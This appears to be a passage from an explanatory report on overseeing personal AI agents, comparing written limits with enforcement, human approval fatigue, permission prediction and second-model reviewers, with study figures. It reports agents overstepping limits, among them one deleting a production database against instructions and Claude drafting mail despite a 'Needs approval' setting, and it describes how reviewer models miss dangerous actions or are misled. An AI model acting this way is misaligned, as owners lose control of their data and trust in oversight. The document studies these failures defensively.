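*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, August 2026) directly compares written limits alone with written limits backed by enforcement. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system they tested, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. They released the test records, the analysis code and a simplified version of the software, so others can recheck the figures.

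Their software sits between the agent and the service it uses. It can refuse a call, hold it for approval, narrow a search, or remove protected information from the answer before the model sees it. The test used simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work, and 71 tasks chosen so the rules would usually apply. Each task ran three times under each of 17 combinations of setup and model, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison covered four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

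| Outcome | No rules | Six written rules | Written rules and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three failures below | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested job done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done without a leak or forbidden change | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

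The fall from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent makes written rules look worse than they were, because most of the failures were protected data reaching the model, which an agent can hardly avoid when the tool returns the whole record. The written rules cut the agent's exact disclosures from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent. They did much less to prevent forbidden changes, which for an owner could mean deleted mail.

Some tasks formed families of near-duplicates. When the researchers gave each family equal weight, enforcement reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

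Enforcement also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. Part of the fall was built into the test, because the policy was meant to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more for approval, and the scoring counted all twelve as unfinished. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, so the study can't show how often enforcement would interfere with ordinary work. The study used a model to judge completion, and a second model's scores were lower but followed the same pattern.

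Thirty-nine trials didn't finish, and the main figures exclude their missing outcomes. Under the worst assumption about those outcomes, the reduction in failures would be 33.8 points. A fault in the simulated services also affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Without those trials, the reduction is 40.5 points. The test didn't cover live services or calls that resume after a person approves them.

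In four trials with enforcement, the agent gave a protected email address in its answer that it had never received. It had worked out the address from the person's name and the usual pattern of addresses at that domain. An agent could similarly infer an owner's illness from a calendar entry for an oncology department, even if the harness had hidden every email from the clinic.

There is a little independent evidence. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, a different enforcement system, raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent across several leading models.

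### Choosing a mechanism for each limit

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, offers a way to decide which limits need enforcement. The framework, published in September by a researcher at IBM, asks how precisely someone can define a limit and how firmly a mechanism can enforce it. A precise limit should get a hard mechanism, meaning one that gives the same answer every time. A fuzzy limit may have to rely on a soft one, such as a model's judgement. For a personal agent, the matches could look like this:

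| Limit | Definition | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Never permanently delete mail | Precise | A credential that doesn't permit it |
| Ask before spending more than $50 | Precise | A confirmation hook that reads the amount |
| Don't email anyone outside my family about my health | Partly precise | Code for the recipients, a label or a model for the topic |
| Keep replies to recruiters friendly | Fuzzy | A written limit |
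| Do not embarrass me | Fuzzy | A written limit, with drafts for anything delicate |

Baracaldo mainly criticizes people who use a prompt to enforce a limit when a hard check is available. The paper calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and compares it to politely asking a model not to delete a database. Its example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The paper also counts the hard limits in OpenClaw's `SOUL.md` as "Pretty Please" enforcement.

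The criticism is fair for a rule such as "never permanently delete mail", because an owner can withhold permission to delete mail permanently and lose little. It doesn't justify rejecting written instructions in general, and Baracaldo doesn't claim that it does. Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance that helps a model choose a suitable plan, and soft enforcement where nothing firmer exists.

It also warns against counting a model's better training and its carefully written prompt as separate layers of protection. Baracaldo advises against having a model check its own actions. When a check needs a model's judgement, a different model is the better choice.

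### Limits with no precise form

The strongest objection to translating wishes into rules is that many of the limits people care about can't be made precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for enforcement outside the model, but concedes that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and that formal policy languages can't express them. It also notes that nothing yet guarantees that a generated policy matches the words it came from.

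Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of these, 17 per cent concerned only reasoning, communication or style, so no check on files, commands or connections could enforce them. The other 83 per cent involved something software could observe, but only about a quarter of those included all the detail a check would need. The rest depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. "Run the full test suite", for example, doesn't name the command that runs the tests.

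Owners of personal agents probably set a larger share of fuzzy limits than programmers do, because many of their worries are about how other people will react. No one has done a comparable count for these owners.

Systems such as Sapien still need a model's judgement to interpret the owner's words, but the model does this once, before the work starts and without hundreds of emails in its context. It is better placed to interpret a limit then than halfway through an inbox. Interpreting the limit early doesn't help if the right answer depends on something the agent will only learn later, such as a reply revealing that a colleague has just lost a parent.

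When part of a limit requires judgment, an owner can let a model decide that part and have it refer unclear cases to the owner. A list of approved recipients and an hourly cap can limit the harm from the model's mistakes.

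## How many approvals an owner can handle

When part of a limit needs judgement, the software can hold the tool call and let the owner decide. The main objection is that people who are asked too often stop reading the requests. They still spend time responding, but they approve a bad email as quickly as the forty good ones before it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or tiredness more than trust in the agent.

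### What a high approval rate shows

Most published figures come from coding agents, which ask permission to run shell commands and change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent.

These figures count answers and don't show whether the user read the request or whether the command was safe. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent of all requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI had a second model review a sample of requests its own staff had approved, the model approved 99.1 per cent. Nearly all of the staff's approvals were probably sound, whether or not anyone had read the requests.

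Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read some things. The comparison is loose, though, because users often reject a plan just to ask for changes.

People switch the approval prompts off, which is a clearer sign of trouble. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

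Some of these users may be supervising by interrupting the agent when needed instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones. Their rate of interrupting the agent also rises, from about 5 to 9 per cent. Interrupting works for a programmer watching the screen, but less well for the owner of an agent that sorts mail overnight.

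### How often people catch a bad request

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

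The decline fits the objection about fatigue, but more than four in five testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and an owner might look more carefully at an email sent in their own name. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its automatic reviewer.

A poor prompt can also lead a reader who isn't tired to make the wrong decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent working with email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

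| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limit and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

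People with the short prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they made only twelve decisions, too few to wear anyone out. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. The file contains the raw invoices, but the user can't tell that from the short prompt.

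Better information cut errors by more than half but doubled the time taken. The last layout may be no better than the plain log, because the difference between them is within the margin of error.

### Asking each time, setting rules or predicting the answer

An owner who can't handle a prompt for every action can either set rules in advance or have software predict what they would say. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares these approaches across 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

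| Approach | What the owner does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Answers every request | Overwhelmed people tend to grant too much |
| Rules in advance | Writes or chooses rules that software applies | The rules have to be exact, and may not suit a later case |
| Prediction | Little or nothing, since a model infers the policy from the request or from past answers | The owner has less control and may not see what the model inferred |

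Four of the five commercial agents asked the user for approval at least some of the time. Users could often avoid the prompts only by using a reviewing model that they could barely control. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and the commercial products were generally better at this.

An owner may also get fewer prompts than a setting indicates. Michael and Roesner connected the Claude chatbot to Gmail and set the creation of drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. The inference may well have been reasonable, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so an owner had no way to get a prompt every time.

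Setting rules in advance saves an owner effort only if the rules decide some actions without the owner. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the actions a model passed to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

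| | Asked about everything | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided everything. Yan's data don't explain the difference, but perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

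Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that decided everything, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counts as unrequested but many travellers would welcome. The participants also had no real money or mail at stake.

### Predicting an owner's permissions

The third approach learns from the owner's past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied how people set permissions and then tried to predict them (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026).

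The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. The possible answers were always share, share this time, refuse this time, and always refuse. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. The researchers had warned participants that this could happen.

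No participant set the right permission for every item, which meant sharing what the task needed and withholding the rest. Only 18.7 per cent set the right permission for at least 90 per cent of the items. Oversharing was much more common than withholding too much. When participants wrongly thought an item was necessary, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Even when they correctly identified an item as unnecessary, they shared it about 38 per cent of the time.

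People often withheld very sensitive data that the task needed. They refused to share a child's name 65 per cent of the time. The study counts a refusal as an error if the tool needed the name, though a parent might reasonably prefer to do without the service.

To predict these choices, the researchers gave a language model a person's earlier answers, along with their age, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. They added recommendations from a second program that looks for people with similar answers. The combined system matched the person's choice on 85.1 per cent of questions that were new to it. It granted 15.2 per cent of the requests the person would have refused, and refused 14.8 per cent of those the person would have granted.

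About 69 per cent of the choices in the data were to share, so a program that granted every request would have been right about 69 per cent of the time. Without any past answers, the system scored slightly lower, at 66.9 per cent, though it correctly refused some requests. Giving it the answers to one to four earlier questions raised its score to 77.7 per cent.

The system can also leave uncertain cases to the owner. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it covered just 25.9 per cent of requests, so the owner would still have to decide the rest.

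The 85 per cent figure also leaves out many of the hardest decisions, because Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave those answers less than half the time, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. Such a predictor also learns what the owner usually allows, so if the owner shares too much, the assistant will too.

### A second model as the reviewer

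As a compromise, agent companies now favour having a second model review the calls and pass only the doubtful ones to the owner. OpenClaw's `auto` mode works this way. Claude Code and Codex try to involve the user even less. When their reviewer blocks a call, the refusal goes back to the agent first, as in Sapien. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent then has to find a safer method or stop and ask.

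Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile instructions. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first one flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

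The reviewer's instructions distinguish a question from an order, so "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a change. That distinction might have stopped Andrew Bird's agent from cancelling a stranger's place after Bird asked about the waitlist.

The companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | What the test used | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | | 0.4% |
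| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code, August | The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | |
| Codex | Requests that OpenAI staff had approved | | 0.9% |
| Codex | Invented cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to an owner worried about mistakes because it comes from real sessions, although it represents only about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could also treat "Tidy up my inbox" as permission to delete mail.

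The reviewer did much worse in an independent test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the reviewer. The miss rate evidently depends heavily on the kind of request, and none of these tests involved an ordinary person's mail.

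A reviewing model can stop a call, but like the agent, it can misread what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security, because their testers misled it into approving commands.

A fallible reviewer may still do better than a person. In Anthropic's study, the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the human testers had refused only 13.6 per cent of them. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier article that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. That is compatible with the study's result, because the typical tester wasn't checking carefully.

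The reviewer greatly reduces interruptions. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed a review. The reviewer denied seven, and only three of those led to a question for the user. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar reviewer in the code editor Cursor. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption.

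In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who have never written code may now rely on a reviewer whose published error rates come from programming work.

### What 200 approvals cost

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls while it sorts an inbox, and the owner takes ten seconds to approve each one. That is within the range of the studies, where participants took about eight seconds per prompt in Yan's and about 16 with the short prompt in Hossain and colleagues'. The approvals would take about 33 minutes. If only ten of the calls send or delete something, and the software asks only about those, the approvals would take 100 seconds.

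Suppose six of the 200 calls are bad. Five are among the ten that send or delete, and the sixth is another kind of call, such as a web search that reveals a medical detail. The table shows how many bad calls get through on average.

| The owner approves | Time | If the owner catches every bad request | If the owner approves one bad request in five unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 calls | 33 minutes | 0 | 1.2 |
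| Only the ten that send or delete | Under 2 minutes | 1 | 2 |

On these numbers, asking about everything is safer as long as the owner checks the last request as carefully as the first. If 200 prompts tire the owner so much that more than two of the six bad requests get through, the short list becomes safer as well as faster.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests, then tires and gets steadily worse. When the system asked for approval of every action, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through. When it asked about 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires instead of fitting the rate to real people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption.

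It is optimistic to assume that the owner approves only one in five bad requests. People in Hossain and colleagues' study approved between 24 and 55 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the prompt, and Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent. Even at one in five, the owner has only a 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, chance of stopping all five bad messages and deletions.

Adding a reviewing model doesn't necessarily help if the owner makes the final decision. Suppose the model misses 17 per cent of bad actions and passes the rest to the owner, who approves one in five of them. The share that gets through is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2, or about 34 per cent. If the model blocked what it caught, only 17 per cent would get through, but the owner couldn't approve an action it had blocked by mistake. In Yan's study, the reviewing model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved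 46 per cent of them.

### Fewer questions and better ones

The owner can instead make one decision about a whole job. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan rather than each step. For the inbox, the plan could be the saved list of 200 messages to delete, which takes just over three minutes to read at one second per line.

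Yan suggests that when the software has to ask about actions one at a time, it should use the owner's answers to ask less often. After the owner approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for everyone else. For an action that the owner can undo, it could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the owner cancels.

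An owner could also test whether they still read requests before approving them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A personal agent's harness could occasionally show a fake request to email a stranger and discard it whatever the owner answers. Approving one would be much better evidence of inattention than a 97 per cent approval rate, but each fake request gives the owner another prompt to answer.
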